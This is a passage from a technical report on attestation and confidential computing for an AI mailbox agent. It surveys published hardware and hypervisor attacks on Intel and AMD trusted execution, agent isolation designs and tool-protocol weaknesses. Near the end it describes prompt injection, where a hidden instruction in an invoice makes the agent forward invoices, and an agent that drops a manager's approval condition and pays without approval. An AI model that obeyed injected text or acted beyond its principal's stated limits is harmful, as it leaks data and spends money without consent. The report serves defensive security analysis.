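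4. **Encryption.** The broker gets a one-hour token from the mail system, encrypts it to the public key in the evidence and signs the reply. The signature prevents an impostor from sending the agent a token for some other mailbox.
5. **Expiry.** The virtual machine decrypts the token and erases the private key. After an hour, the mail server stops accepting the token.
6. **Renewal.** Shortly before then, the virtual machine repeats the process with a new key pair and a new nonce, and the broker applies its current policy. If the company has removed an old agent version from its approved list in the meantime, that version gets no further tokens.

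If the agent checks the mailbox every five minutes, it uses each token about twelve times and goes through attestation 24 times a day. An impostor can still forward every message, but it gets only an encrypted token. So does a gateway that ends the TLS connection before the traffic reaches the virtual machine, an arrangement Gu and colleagues describe in some cloud services.

In the passport model, the verifier's signed result must also contain the public key's hash. Otherwise, anyone who copied the result could use it to request the token.

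The check is harder if several programs share one confidential VM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's version of Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Each machine's launch measurement covers its base software but not the containers that start later, so two containers on the same machine have identical measurements. A broker that checked only the launch measurement would give the invoice agent's token to any container on the machine. Confidential AI therefore had to add a separate identity for each workload, but giving the invoice agent its own VM is simpler.

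The broker also holds the credentials for every agent it serves, which makes it a valuable target. Confidential AI runs its broker in a confidential VM too. The company could do the same, but then whoever loads the credentials into the broker has to check the broker's attestation first.

### If the host is compromised after release

Suppose a malicious invoice takes over the agent's PDF reader at 10:10, ten minutes after the broker released a one-hour token. The malware can read the token in memory and send out a copy. The broker cannot take the token back, but the company can ask the mail server to revoke it, which works at once if the server checks each token against a list. If the server instead accepts any correctly signed token until it expires, the copy works until 11:00. A one-hour token copied at a random moment stays usable for 30 minutes on average.

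Expiry protects less against malware that stays on the machine, because the launch measurement is still correct at the next renewal. If the malware controls the virtual machine's operating system, it can request a report with its own public key in the report data, and the processor will sign it. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues require that only signed code be able to request evidence, but an attacker who takes over that code can request it too.

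Repeated attestation can reveal a restart with different software, or firmware older than a newly raised minimum version. But even with IMA, it misses code that exists only in the PDF reader's memory, so the company may first learn of the attack from unusual logins in the mail server's records.

The company then has to revoke the token, block the machine at the broker and restart the agent from an approved image. The restart clears the malware from memory, but the malicious invoice is still in the mailbox, and the agent may open it again. The company also has to fix the PDF reader, approve the new measurement and remove the old one from the broker's list.

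## Attacks on the hardware and its limits

Releasing the mailbox token is safe only if the processor keeps its signing key inside the chip and its memory protection keeps out the relevant attacker. Researchers have defeated both protections on current servers. Some attacks required opening the machine, while others required only control of the cloud host's software.

### Attacks that require opening the server

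The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the processor. Installing it requires physical access to the server. TEE.fail, the best-known of these attacks, also requires a compromised operating-system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

| Attack | Published | Server memory | Cost of equipment | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
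| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 (older) | About $1,000 | Intel SGX: forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX: reading and changing protected memory. AMD SEV-SNP: forged reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 (current) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX: the signing key. AMD SEV-SNP: keys inside a confidential VM |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel TDX: a VM's memory and its launch measurement. Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP: integrity of memory |

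The figures for the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment. The Battering RAM team had already broken AMD's protections with $10 of equipment in 2024, according to SecurityWeek, and Battering RAM got past the defences that Intel and AMD have since added.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, undermined the first premise most, by extracting the signing key from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. Earlier research had put the cost of such an attack setup at around $170,000. With the key, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running an unprotected language-model front end, by presenting NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

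On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. AMD's option for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor did not prevent this, because it does not hide the ciphertext on the memory's wiring. According to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, AMD's attestation keys were also compromised, but Chuang and colleagues describe extracting only Intel's.

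An attacker with an interposer may be able to steal keys without forging anything. The same team attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all share one master key, and obtained that key from a single machine without tampering with its attestation. The private key that the invoice agent uses to receive its token might be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper attack, using equipment small enough to leave in place. The $159 cost excludes development and assembly. An attacker who controls the host needs only one brief visit to the server and can do everything else from software. On TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. They also gave a machine of their own the launch measurement of a trusted one, so it passed attestation with a false measurement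 signed by a genuine key, as in the TPM reset attacks.

### Why one stolen key harms everyone

Unlike an ordinary burglary at a data centre, the theft of an attestation key can harm people who have never dealt with the key's owner. The thief can sign reports on a laptop, and those people may trust them because the certificate chain still leads to Intel's root key and the signature does not show which computer produced it.

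The thief therefore doesn't need to break into the company's cloud provider. Anyone can buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract its key in private and present reports signed with it to brokers anywhere. A broker that accepts reports from every genuine Intel processor is trusting all their owners not to do this.

Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let any computer join, wherever it is, if it presents a valid attestation report. They targeted BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars in transactions a month, and showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

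If the mailbox broker checks only the attestation report, the thief can forge one that claims the approved measurement, supply a fresh key pair and decrypt the token at home. Binding the connection to the report doesn't prevent this, because the thief writes the report. The broker is better protected if it also checks that the machine belongs to the company, using a credential that the thief cannot produce with the attestation key. A forged report alone would then not be enough to get the token.

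Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate if it knows about the theft. But a forged report looks like a genuine one, so Intel may never find out. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't help, because the machines in the experiment already had it.

### Why Intel and AMD leave physical attacks out

Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and continues to treat such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD likewise announces no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that SEV-SNP was never meant to cover such attacks.

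When Intel and AMD moved confidential computing from PCs to servers, they gave up freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the last value written to it, in order to protect more memory. The older SGX on PCs could detect both altered memory and old memory that somebody had put back, but it protected only up to 512 MB. Server processors protect up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much. They also use deterministic encryption, which TEE.fail exploits.

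Nobody can add these guarantees to the servers now in use. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), also think a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

### Attacks from the host's software

A second group of attacks needs no interposer. The attacker controls the hypervisor, which confidential VMs are supposed to protect against. The equipment costs little or nothing beyond the server.

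| Attack | Published | Access needed | What falls | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP: the correct running of programs in the VM | Microcode patches |
| TDXRay | April 2026 | Hypervisor | Intel TDX: users' prompts | Developers should change the software inside the VM |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP: data in the VM's registers, including a disk key | Microcode dated August, firmware for server makers planned for November |
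| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, the server's BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | AMD SEV-SNP: reading and changing memory, forged reports | Firmware dated August, further firmware for server makers planned for December |

A language model's tokenizer splits text into word fragments and looks each one up in a table. When the model runs in a confidential VM, the host can't read the text, but it can observe which parts of memory the tokenizer visits. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that TDXRay used these observations to recover prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. The VM was unmodified and its memory stayed encrypted.

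In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent the leak by following its guidance to write software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD takes the same view of access patterns, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). Encryption libraries often follow that rule, but the tokenizer in this attack did not. Intel's answer is technically sound, but few companies that rent a machine for an agent will rewrite a tokenizer, so most customers remain exposed.

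Like tokenizers, systems that save work by using only part of a model at a time can leak text. *SparSEEty* (2026) extracts word fragments from them using patterns the host can see, such as which memory pages the virtual machine uses and which disk sectors it requests. If the invoice agent calls a model on another machine, the risk from these leaks is on that machine, but the same text passes through both. The mailbox token is at less risk because the agent mostly copies it whole instead of looking up its parts in a table.

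*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on integrity in which a host can interfere with programs running in a confidential VM. CISPA, the German research centre where they work, lists demonstrations against OpenSSH (which controls remote logins), sudo (which grants administrator rights on Linux) and RSA keys. A host that can get past the login check can enter the VM and read the token there without breaking the memory encryption, and the launch measurement remains correct. The flaw affects all five generations of AMD's Zen processors.

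The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that Skyfall's most striking result, the recovery of the disk key, came from a test machine whose kernel the researchers had changed to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could get the same effect with a known technique. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks of AMD's decrypted microcode, so the flaw affects more than virtual machines.

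Mior is the more serious of the two for a key broker. In one test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports describing a harmless one. In another, the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory, again with ciphertext hiding on. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, as untrusted, so AMD can't dismiss Mior as it dismissed the interposer attacks.

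### What reviewers found in Intel TDX

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel, at Intel's invitation, in mid-2025. The review covered version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines. That version added live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server.

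Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that the team found five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. The team read the code by hand and also used Google's own AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most serious vulnerability, according to CRN's *Intel*, could let a malicious host make a virtual machine debuggable while moving it. The host could then read all the machine's memory, even though the machine had already passed attestation. A broker that had already released the token would have had no warning. Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities.

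Microsoft and Intel's separate review of version 1.5 lists six vulnerabilities. On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) warned of TDX firmware flaws that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a customer's memory. Google had already updated its servers. In November, Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reported more than 200 new vulnerabilities from Intel and AMD, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the 200 still had no fix.

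Vulnerability counts are a poor way to rank the two companies, because they depend on how hard each company and its critics looked, and a company that invites reviewers will find more to report. Intel (2026) advertises one such count, in which AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in its confidential-computing firmware from 2023 to 2025. The steady discovery of new flaws is more informative, and because of it a broker should assume that the processors it accepts today contain some that nobody has published.

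### Does it protect against the cloud operator?

The case against relying on confidential computing in someone else's data centre has four premises:

1. Vendors sell it as protection from the cloud operator.
2. The operator has physical access to its servers.
3. Someone with physical access and control of the host can read protected memory or forge reports with cheap equipment.
4. The chip makers do not defend against this.

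Therefore confidential computing does not protect customers from the operator.

Intel and AMD accept the fourth premise, and the published attacks support the third. The first is largely true. SecurityWeek describes SGX and SEV-SNP as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders. AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP does exclude physical attacks, but a customer who reads only the product description would not know that.

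Defenders mostly dispute the second premise, because an operator's staff do not all have the same access. An administrator who manages hypervisors from an office may never enter the data centre, and a technician who replaces memory modules may have no rights over the hypervisor. TEE.fail and DDRop require both kinds of access. Defenders therefore argue that confidential computing stops the likelier threats, curious staff and compromised management software, and makes the others harder to carry out. Without it, an intruder in the management software might read thousands of customers' memory at once, whereas an interposer has to be installed in one server at a time and somebody may find it.

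That reply holds for most individual employees and remote intruders, but not for the provider as a whole. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an interposer could be installed. A provider acting under a government order can assign both a technician and an administrator to the attack. The reply also fails for small hosts and blockchain networks, where one person may own the server, run the hypervisor and keep the machine at home.

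The software attacks are a different problem because they succeed from inside compromised management software, which is what customers are protected from according to the reply. AMD patches such flaws, and Intel patches those in its own module, so the claim holds on an updated machine until someone finds another flaw. This is probably good enough for an accounts mailbox, since few attackers would plant hardware in a major cloud data centre to read invoices. A key that controls large payments, or data that interests a government, needs a machine the company guards itself.

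### What a relying party can do

No single remedy covers all the attackers.

| Remedy | Outsider with a stolen signing key | Hostile host software | Operator who can open the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Blocks keys from other chips | No help | No help |
| Proof of location | Blocks machines outside the approved sites | No help | Little help, because the operator usually supplies the proof |
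| Minimum patch level | No help against TEE.fail | Helps once a patch exists | No help |
| Stronger memory integrity | Could prevent some thefts and forgeries | Little help | Helps, depending on the design |

The broker can use a list of approved processors to accept reports only from chips known to be in secure buildings. It then rejects any report signed with a key from a server bought at auction. A company with ten servers of its own can easily keep such a list. In a large cloud, the invoice agent may start on a different machine each time, so the provider would have to publish its processors' identities, as Meta does for WhatsApp's Private Processing.

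Proof of location is looser, showing that the hardware is in a recognised cloud without identifying the chip. Chuang and colleagues, who disclosed TEE.fail, observe that services seem to have moved towards such checks since then, and that several blockchain projects are introducing both methods. AMD's provider-specific signing keys already do part of this job. The proof usually depends on the provider's word, so it helps against outside attackers but not against the provider itself. Even so, it restricts a stolen key to use in a recognised location, where otherwise it could be used anywhere in the world.

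Patch rules are hard to apply in practice. AMD published its bulletin on StackWarp, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (2026), on 15 January, and some of the patches it lists date from the previous October. A broker needs version values to tell a patched machine from an unpatched one, but AMD didn't add a table of those values for its main EPYC servers until 27 February. With Mior, if a broker demands the complete fix, there may be no qualifying machine at its provider in early December, and the invoice agent would stop. A more lenient rule would release the token to a machine whose reports a hostile host can forge. During such a gap, the company could reasonably keep the mailbox running and withhold its more dangerous credentials.

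TPMs also need updates, including firmware TPMs, which avoid the attacks that reset a separate chip. TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026) reported flaws in AMD's TPM code in August, when fixes had been available since May.

Memory integrity protection at least partly addresses the cause of the physical attacks. TDX has an optional mode that uses cryptography to detect some changes to memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that their attack on another customer's virtual machine worked only in the default mode, but that they could forge the measurement of a machine they had launched themselves even in the optional mode. Turning that mode on would therefore protect the company's agent from this attack, but would not stop an impostor from deceiving its broker. Closing both gaps requires freshness, meaning that the processor can detect old data replayed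 into memory, and this requires new processors.

### Keys that last as long as the chip

All the remedies above assume that the signature algorithm is sound. If it isn't, attestation keys are unusually hard to replace. A website's operator can switch to a new certificate with a new algorithm in an afternoon, but the key inside each NVIDIA H100 works only with the algorithm NVIDIA made it for. AMD's processors derive their signing keys, so new firmware could in principle derive one for a different algorithm. AMD would still have to certify the new keys, and every verifier would need updating to check them.

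Servers also stay in use for a long time. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is ending SGX in favour of TDX but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

A broken signature algorithm would do more harm than a stolen key. A thief with one chip's key can impersonate only that chip, which a list of approved processors may exclude, but someone who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could issue a certificate for any chip on the list.

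It is still unknown whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 affect attestation signatures. If they do, attackers could forge attestations to deceive brokers from then on, but could not undo decisions already made. Encrypted traffic, however, can be recorded now and decrypted once a method exists. The one-hour mailbox token would have expired long before then, but the attacker could still read the invoices.

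Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX. Intel also claims to be the first processor maker with "Post-Quantum Ready Cryptography" in its platforms. That phrase could refer to the signatures on firmware updates or to those on attestation reports, so a company buying machines to last into the 2030s should ask which Intel means.

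## Which parts of an agent can be protected

Even a processor with no known flaws protects only what is inside the attested boundary. Parts of an agent often run outside it, and a useful agent has to send data out. The company therefore has to decide which parts of its mailbox agent to run inside the confidential VM and what each part may send out.

### The mailbox agent, part by part

| Part | Can it be inside? | Protection inside | Exposure outside |
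|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | Yes | Memory isolation, and a measurement of its code | The host sees when the program communicates, with whom and how much |
| Model | Yes, on a confidential GPU | Memory isolation on the processor and the GPU | The operator of an outside model reads every prompt and can change every answer |
| Short-term context | Yes | The same as for the program and the model | Any text in a model call or tool call reaches the recipient |
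| Long-term memory | In part, because the disk belongs to the host | Encryption and an integrity check before the agent writes to disk | The host can delete the file or supply an old copy |
| Credentials | Yes | Release only after attestation, then memory isolation | The mail server receives the token, and a copy works from anywhere |
| Tools | Only those the company runs itself | The same as for the program | The operator of an outside tool sees the request and can return anything |
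| Other agents | Yes, each in its own boundary or a shared one | Attestation of each agent, and protected messages | The receiving agent can pass the data on |

An agent's access token should stay out of the model's context. The model only has to choose an action, such as fetching new mail, and the control program can then add the token to the request. If the program puts the token in the prompt, the token goes to whatever machine runs the model, and the model may repeat it in an answer.

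The key-value cache stores a model's intermediate results for the text it has already processed. Someone who reads the cache may be able to reconstruct the conversation, so the cache needs the same protection as the prompt.

Long-term memory is harder to protect because it has to survive a restart. Many agents keep their notes in a vector store, a database that finds entries with a similar meaning. An ordinary vector store needs unencrypted data to compare entries, so the company has to run it inside the boundary or let the store's operator read the notes. According to a survey by Forough and colleagues, no deployed confidential-computing framework protected vector stores at the time.

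They also warn that an operator who cannot read any content may still learn which tools an agent calls, how often it searches its memory and how many rounds a task takes. For the mailbox agent, a sudden series of connections to a law firm could itself be revealing.

### An attested agent with an outside model

Many companies will run the agent's program in a confidential VM but use a model through an ordinary API, because the developers of many leading models do not let others run them. An invoice then goes through four steps:

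1. The program uses the token to fetch the invoice.
2. It combines the invoice with its instructions and notes, and sends this prompt to the model provider over TLS.
3. The provider's servers decrypt the prompt, run the model and return an answer, such as an instruction to file the invoice under a certain supplier.
4. The program carries out the instruction.

The agent's attestation covers the program that performs steps 1, 2 and 4, but nothing in step 3. The cloud provider cannot read the invoice, but the model provider can. If the same company provides both, the confidential VM does little to keep the invoice secret from that company, though it still protects the token.

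The model provider could also replace the model without changing the agent's measurement, and an intruder on the provider's servers could send back an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The measured program should therefore treat the model's answers as untrusted input, like the invoices, and carry out only actions that the company has permitted.

The company could avoid the outside API by running an open model on a confidential GPU. It could also choose a provider that runs its model in a TEE. The agent would then be a relying party and would have to check the provider's attestation before sending a prompt.

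If neither is practical, the program can replace names and account numbers with placeholders and restore the real values when the answer comes back. CMIF, a research system in the survey by Forough and colleagues, replaces sensitive words with similar ones, partly at random. Placeholders suit invoices better because the bookkeeping system needs the exact values. With either method, the provider still sees the rest of the text.

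### Several agents in one confidential VM

A company with many agents could give each its own confidential VM, but these are slow to start. Omega, the platform in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, instead runs many agents in one SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. Its design uses three of AMD's privilege levels:

- **Level 0**, the most powerful, holds a small monitor with a vTPM.
- **Level 1** holds the platform software, which starts the agents, carries their messages and checks what they try to do.
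- **Level 2** holds the agents and the language model. An agent has no direct access to the network or the disk, so every request has to go through level 1.

The privilege levels keep agents out of the platform's memory, but they do not separate agents from one another, because all agents run at level 2. The platform software separates them by managing their page tables, so a bug in that software could expose one agent's data to another.

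The launch measurement is the same for every agent in the virtual machine. Omega distinguishes them with what it calls differential attestation:

1. **Platform.** On first use, the user sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the report and the vTPM's measurements, then sets up an encrypted channel with that key.
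2. **Agent.** When someone first calls an agent, Omega measures its code, model, data and policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
3. **Request.** For each request, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these hashes with the stored ones and a fresh nonce.

Two agents share the platform's evidence but have different hashes in the second step, so a user can tell which agent produced an answer. Omega also doesn't need to attest the whole machine again for every request. But the processor measures only the start of the chain, so the agents' hashes are only as reliable as Omega's software.

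The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that processor and GPU attestation works correctly.

Omega also checks each call to a tool or another agent against a written policy. A policy can restrict the tools, files and addresses an agent may use, limit the number of calls, or require the user's confirmation. In tests, five kinds of attack that misled the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without policies and in none with them. However, one kind, which changed the amount of a money transfer, failed only if the user refused to confirm the transfer.

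The researchers had written a policy for each attack they tested, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules, not that a company would think of the right rules in advance. The policies also only partly restored the agent's usefulness. With one model, the agent made the correct tool call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with policies.

The tested prototype included neither the separation into privilege levels nor the measured boot, so the experiments provide no evidence about how well either works.

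### Separate virtual machines with shared memory

The alternative is to put each component in its own confidential VM. Two confidential VMs on one server normally communicate through memory that the hypervisor can read, so the components have to encrypt and decrypt every message they exchange.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2025), in *CAEC*, remove this step for realms, Arm's confidential VMs. Their modified firmware lets realms share a region of memory that the hypervisor cannot read:

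1. One realm sets aside the region.
2. The firmware gives each realm a unique identifier and includes it in the realm's attestation report. Each realm's owner checks the other realm's report and passes the identifier to its own realm.
3. The first realm offers the region to the second, with permission to read it or to read and write. The second realm accepts.
4. The firmware connects them only if each has named the other. The first realm can withdraw access later.

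A hypervisor could wait until the owners have checked a realm, then shut it down and start a malicious one at the same memory address. The malicious realm would get a new identifier, so it could not take over the connection.

This design needs no new Arm hardware, because firmware enforces the separation between realms. It would not work on SEV-SNP, where the reverse map table allows only one owner for each page. Abdollahi and colleagues think Intel could support a similar design on TDX by changing the TDX module.

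In the researchers' tests, encrypting the messages took up to 209 times as many processor cycles as sharing memory. Realms that shared one copy of a language model used 16.6% to 44.4% less memory in total. No commercial processor supported Arm CCA at the time, so they measured speed on a small board that imitates realms without the hardware isolation.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) builds on CAEC to run agents on phones and similar devices. The agent, the model and third-party applications each get their own realm. Each realm starts from a public image that contains no secrets. Its owner sends the model weights, system prompt or other private material only after checking the attestation report. An application that holds an API key can therefore serve the agent without giving it the key.

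AgenTEE mainly protects these companies from each other and from the device. The user still types requests into an ordinary app, so a compromised operating system on the phone could read them.

The researchers tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models. Answers took at most 5.15% longer than with ordinary processes on the same board. However, the researchers measured only calls between the agent and the model, and the typical answer took 98 to 485 seconds, long enough to hide almost any communication delay. The experiment shows that the design works, but it is weak evidence of how much the design would slow an agent that makes many quick tool calls.

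### Limiting where the data can go

With CAEC, a realm that receives the company's invoices can still send them to the outside world. Attestation identifies the code in that realm, but somebody has to trust the code not to leak them, which is difficult if an agent writes some of its code while running.

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents MICA, which extends CAEC to control connections. Each realm gives the firmware a policy that lists its permitted connections and can also restrict those of its partners. The firmware checks that the policies agree, then blocks all other connections, including memory shared with the host. A realm cannot change its policy afterwards. A single attestation report for the whole group contains each realm's measurement and policy and lists the active connections.

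For the mailbox, the company could put the agent, its PDF reader and any code it writes in one realm, and a small network program in another. Only the network program could connect to the outside, and it could reach only the mail server and the bookkeeping system. A hijacked agent could still read the invoices but could not open a connection to any other server.

An agent that can reach only approved addresses might still use an approved mail server to send data elsewhere. The network program therefore has to limit actions as well as addresses, for example by allowing the agent to read mail but not send it.

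MICA works only for realms on the same server and does not eliminate timing leaks. The work also had to use emulated Arm hardware. The reported time for group attestation was 246 milliseconds for two realms and 598 for three.

### Attestation for tool connections

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools over MCP is an MCP server. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, found three weaknesses in the protocol's December 2024 version:

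- A server declares its own capabilities, and the agent has no way to check them.
- A server can send a prompt to the agent's model and label it as the user's.
- The output of all servers goes into the same context, so one server can influence what the agent does with another.

AttestMCP is a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol. An authority issues each server a certificate that lists what it may do, and every message carries a code that shows which server sent it. Prompts from servers carry a label, and the user must approve any data transfer between servers.

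In 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024, the extension reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users read approval requests carefully, but they admit that users may not.

The results for attacks that spread between servers are also hard to reconcile. Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP reduced the rate of these attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%. But in a separate comparison, the rate was 31.7% with user approval, which is AttestMCP's default, and 8.7% with a complete ban on transfers. The ban also reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. The company is unlikely to get the 8.7% rate without this loss of function.

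Despite its name, AttestMCP does not use hardware attestation. A server's publisher gets a certificate by proving control of a web domain or a software package account. Nobody measures the server's code, so an operator who replaces it keeps the certificate. Forough and colleagues classify AttestMCP as "TEE-backed", which is wrong for the design that Maloyan and Namiot describe.

A hardware report from the server would add the missing evidence about its code, and the certificate would still show what the server is allowed to do. According to Forough and colleagues, there is no standard way to combine the report and the certificate.

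### Gaps in the existing designs

Forough and colleagues compare seven systems, including Omega, AttestMCP and CAEC, against nine security goals. The table shows how many of the seven cover each goal.

| Goal | Directly | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping inputs secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeping the model secret | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Running the intended code | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeping memory secret | 1 | 4 | 2 |
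| Protecting tool calls from alteration | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Showing who sent a message | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tracing where a result came from | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Showing that evidence and messages are fresh | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting side channels | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Only Omega and AttestMCP protect tool calls, and AttestMCP does so without a TEE. No system fully covers freshness, so an agent may act on another agent's old message or outdated attestation. The goals for tools and cooperating agents have so little coverage partly because three of the seven systems were built only to run a model.

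The survey's counts overstate some protections. The survey credits Omega with partial resistance to side channels, but Omega's threat model excludes side-channel attacks. Only CAEC gets a full mark for memory secrecy, but it protects memory shared between running realms, not the notes an agent stores on disk.

### A delegation in three steps

Suppose a manager asks agent A, an office assistant, to prepare a payment to a supplier. A delegates the task to agent B, the invoice agent, which calls the bank's payment tool. Both agents and the tool run on attested machines.

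| Step | Message | What attestation shows | What is left of the permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to A | "Prepare a payment of $4,800 to this supplier, but don't send it until I approve" | The approved version of A is running | Everything |
| A to B | "Pay this supplier $4,800" | The approved version of B is running | The supplier and the amount |
| B to the tool | A command to pay $4,800 now | The approved version of the tool is running | The supplier and the amount |

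A's model leaves out the condition when it summarises the request, so the bank sends the money without the manager's approval. Nobody has broken into a machine or altered a message, and every attestation report is valid. Forough and colleagues explain that the user's intent exists only as ordinary language in the agents' contexts, where each agent may change or misread it. They know of no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within the user's permission.

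Even the evidence about the code does not pass automatically along the chain. If the manager's computer checks only A, the manager must rely on A's list of acceptable versions of B, and on B's list for the tool. If A accepts a version of B with a known flaw, the manager will not find out. A and B could forward the reports they receive, but the manager's computer would then need reference values for other organisations' software. A's check of B may also be out of date, since A may have made it hours before delegating the task.

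A signed permission would solve much of this problem. The manager's computer could sign a statement that names the supplier, sets the maximum amount, requires approval and expires at the end of the day. A and B would pass it on and could add limits but not remove any. The payment tool would refuse a command without the manager's signed approval, so A's careless summary would do no harm. This works for conditions a program can check, but not for an instruction such as "pay whatever looks urgent".

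Existing designs provide parts of this solution. Omega lets the user attach a policy to a request. If B ran on Omega and the manager's policy reached it, a rule requiring confirmation would stop the payment. MICA's group report covers the code, the connections and the policies for those connections, but not what the manager permitted. BlockA2A, another system in the survey, records agents' actions on a blockchain, which would help the company investigate the payment after it was made.

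### An old copy of the agent's memory

Suppose the invoice agent pays a bill on Tuesday, records the payment in its encrypted memory file, and restarts on Wednesday. The host gives it Monday's copy of the file. The copy decrypts correctly and passes its integrity check because the agent wrote it. The attestation report is also correct because the approved program is running on a genuine processor. The agent finds no record of the payment and pays the bill again.

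This is a rollback attack. SEV-SNP's protection against restored memory pages does not extend to files on the host's disk.

To detect the attack, the agent needs a counter that the host cannot turn back. Omega's storage design encrypts each memory entry and gives it a number from a trusted counter. If the counter is at 119 and the newest entry on the disk is 118, an entry is missing. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes this mechanism but reports no test of it.

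The counter has to be stored where the host cannot roll it back. A vTPM does not help if the host stores its state, because the host can restore an old copy of that too. The company's key broker is a better place, since the host does not control it and the agent already contacts it every hour for a new token. The agent could send the broker the number and hash of its newest entry after each payment, and retrieve them after a restart. If it sent them only once an hour, the host could still erase up to an hour of memory.

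A crash between updating the counter and writing the entry can look like an attack. If the agent updates the counter first, it later finds a gap that a person has to investigate. If it writes the entry first, it may find one more entry than the counter shows, which it can safely accept if the entry is genuine and next in order.

In MICA, if the host restores a snapshot of a running realm, the group's attestation becomes invalid and the realms have to form a new group. This does not detect when a realm later reads an old file.

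For payments, the easiest defence is outside the agent. The bookkeeping system can reject a second payment for the same invoice number, whatever the agent remembers. But the agent may hold the only record that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent, and if the host erases that record, the agent may pay the fraudster.

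## What attestation says about an agent's behaviour

Suppose an invoice arrives in the accounts mailbox with an instruction, hidden in white text, to forward last year's invoices to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The processor is genuine, the measurement is on the approved list, and nobody has read the machine's memory. Every attestation report remains valid throughout the theft because the approved program sent the invoices.

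This attack, prompt injection, does not affect the first five premises of the argument, but it makes the sixth one false, that the measured program does what the relying party wants.

### Code, model, execution and conduct

A statement that an agent "is attested" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can attestation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code identity: the approved program is running | A measurement of the program | Yes |
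| Model identity: the approved model is answering | A measurement of the model's weights | Only if the model runs inside the boundary and measured code hashes the weights |
| Correct execution: this answer came from that program and model | A signed hash of the input and the answer | Yes, while the isolation holds |
| Good conduct: the answer or action was acceptable | Rules, tests and human judgement | No |

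Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation proves the identity of code, but not that the code is benign. Bicakci makes the same distinction for a system that scores grant applications. Attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

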